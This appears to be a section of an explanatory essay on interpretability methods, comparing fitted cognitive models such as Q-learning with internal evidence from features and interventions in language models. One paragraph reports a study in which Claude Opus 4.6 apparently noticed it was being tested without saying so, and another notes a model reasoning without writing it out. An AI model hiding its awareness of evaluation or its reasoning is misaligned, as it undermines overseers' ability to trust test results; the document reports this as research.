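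### When the two kinds of evidence agree

Agreement between a fitted model and internal evidence is most convincing when either could have contradicted the other. Demircan and colleagues' results partly meet this condition. Q-learning could have fitted Llama's choices even if no feature in Llama resembled Q-learning's prediction errors, and the feature that did resemble them might not have influenced the choices. Choosing one setting to suit both the choices and the activations weakened the test a little.

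Researchers then have evidence that the network carries out one step of the formula, not just that the formula predicts its choices. They still haven't shown that the other steps take place. For example, finding a prediction error in the network does not show that the network multiplies it by a fixed learning rate. A different algorithm could also pass the same interventions, as with the two ways of computing XOR.

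In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against the common shortcut of inferring what a component does from an intervention that shows only that it matters. They recommend stating the proposed operation in advance, then predicting which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same. A fitted cognitive model makes this easier because it already contains those quantities. If a feature carries the prediction error for option A, changing that feature should alter A's value on the next trial and leave B's value unchanged.

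### When they conflict

Suppose Q-learning predicts a network's choices well, but removing the feature that best matches Q-learning's prediction error has no effect. The network may still use prediction errors, because other parts of it may have taken over the removed feature's role. Hu and colleagues point out that later components can partly make up for disabled attention heads, and by different amounts for different inputs. In Demircan and colleagues' word-list task, features that matched the prediction error soon reappeared in the blocks after the one they had changed. Removing the matching features from several blocks at once would be a better test.

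The network may also store the quantity in a form the researchers didn't look for, as Anderson's argument about mental images allows. For example, a linear probe can miss a value that depends on a combination of activations. So a failed search is weaker evidence than an intervention that has a clear effect in the wrong direction.

If reversing the feature thought to encode prediction error made the network choose the rewarded option more often, that feature would not play the role that prediction error has in the fitted model. Researchers could still use the model to predict choices under familiar conditions, but they should stop presenting it as a description of the network's internal steps unless they find another feature that behaves as predicted.

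Behavior sometimes gives researchers a reason to revise the internal account. If Claude's errors in long additions were forgotten carries, and almost never sums that were 10 too high, the two-path account would have to be revised for those problems, because an explanation of how a network produces its answers must also explain its errors. This would be true however clearly the paths appeared in the analysis of 36 + 59. Before revising the account, researchers should check that both kinds of evidence come from the same prompts and settings, since a change of format can change the strategy.

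### When only one is available

Most people who study commercial models can see only the models' answers. They can still use diagnostic items to rule out strategies, and they can test hypotheses drawn from open models. For example, they can check whether a commercial model's errors in long lists come from neighboring groups, as they do in an open model. A match would be evidence that the two models use a similar procedure, but not that they use the same mechanism to carry it out.

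A model's answers alone are least reliable when it may behave differently under test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model had noticed it was being tested but hadn't mentioned this in its text. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

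Without behavioral tests, internal evidence can show that a mechanism exists and influences the output on some prompts, but not how often the network relies on it in ordinary use or how well it works there. Even a detailed circuit analysis usually covers only one task.

Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proven difficult, and two major teams have changed their priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks. The team now focuses more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text is a less complete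 record of how it reached an answer. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems.

Cammarata is less cautious about full explanations in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire. The essay argues that networks only seemed tangled because of flaws in an early image model and in researchers' tools. With ordinary improvements to that model's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata extends this finding to most neurons in much larger models. If it holds for language models, researchers could look for a latent variable directly in the neurons, without training a sparse autoencoder for every task as Demircan and colleagues did.
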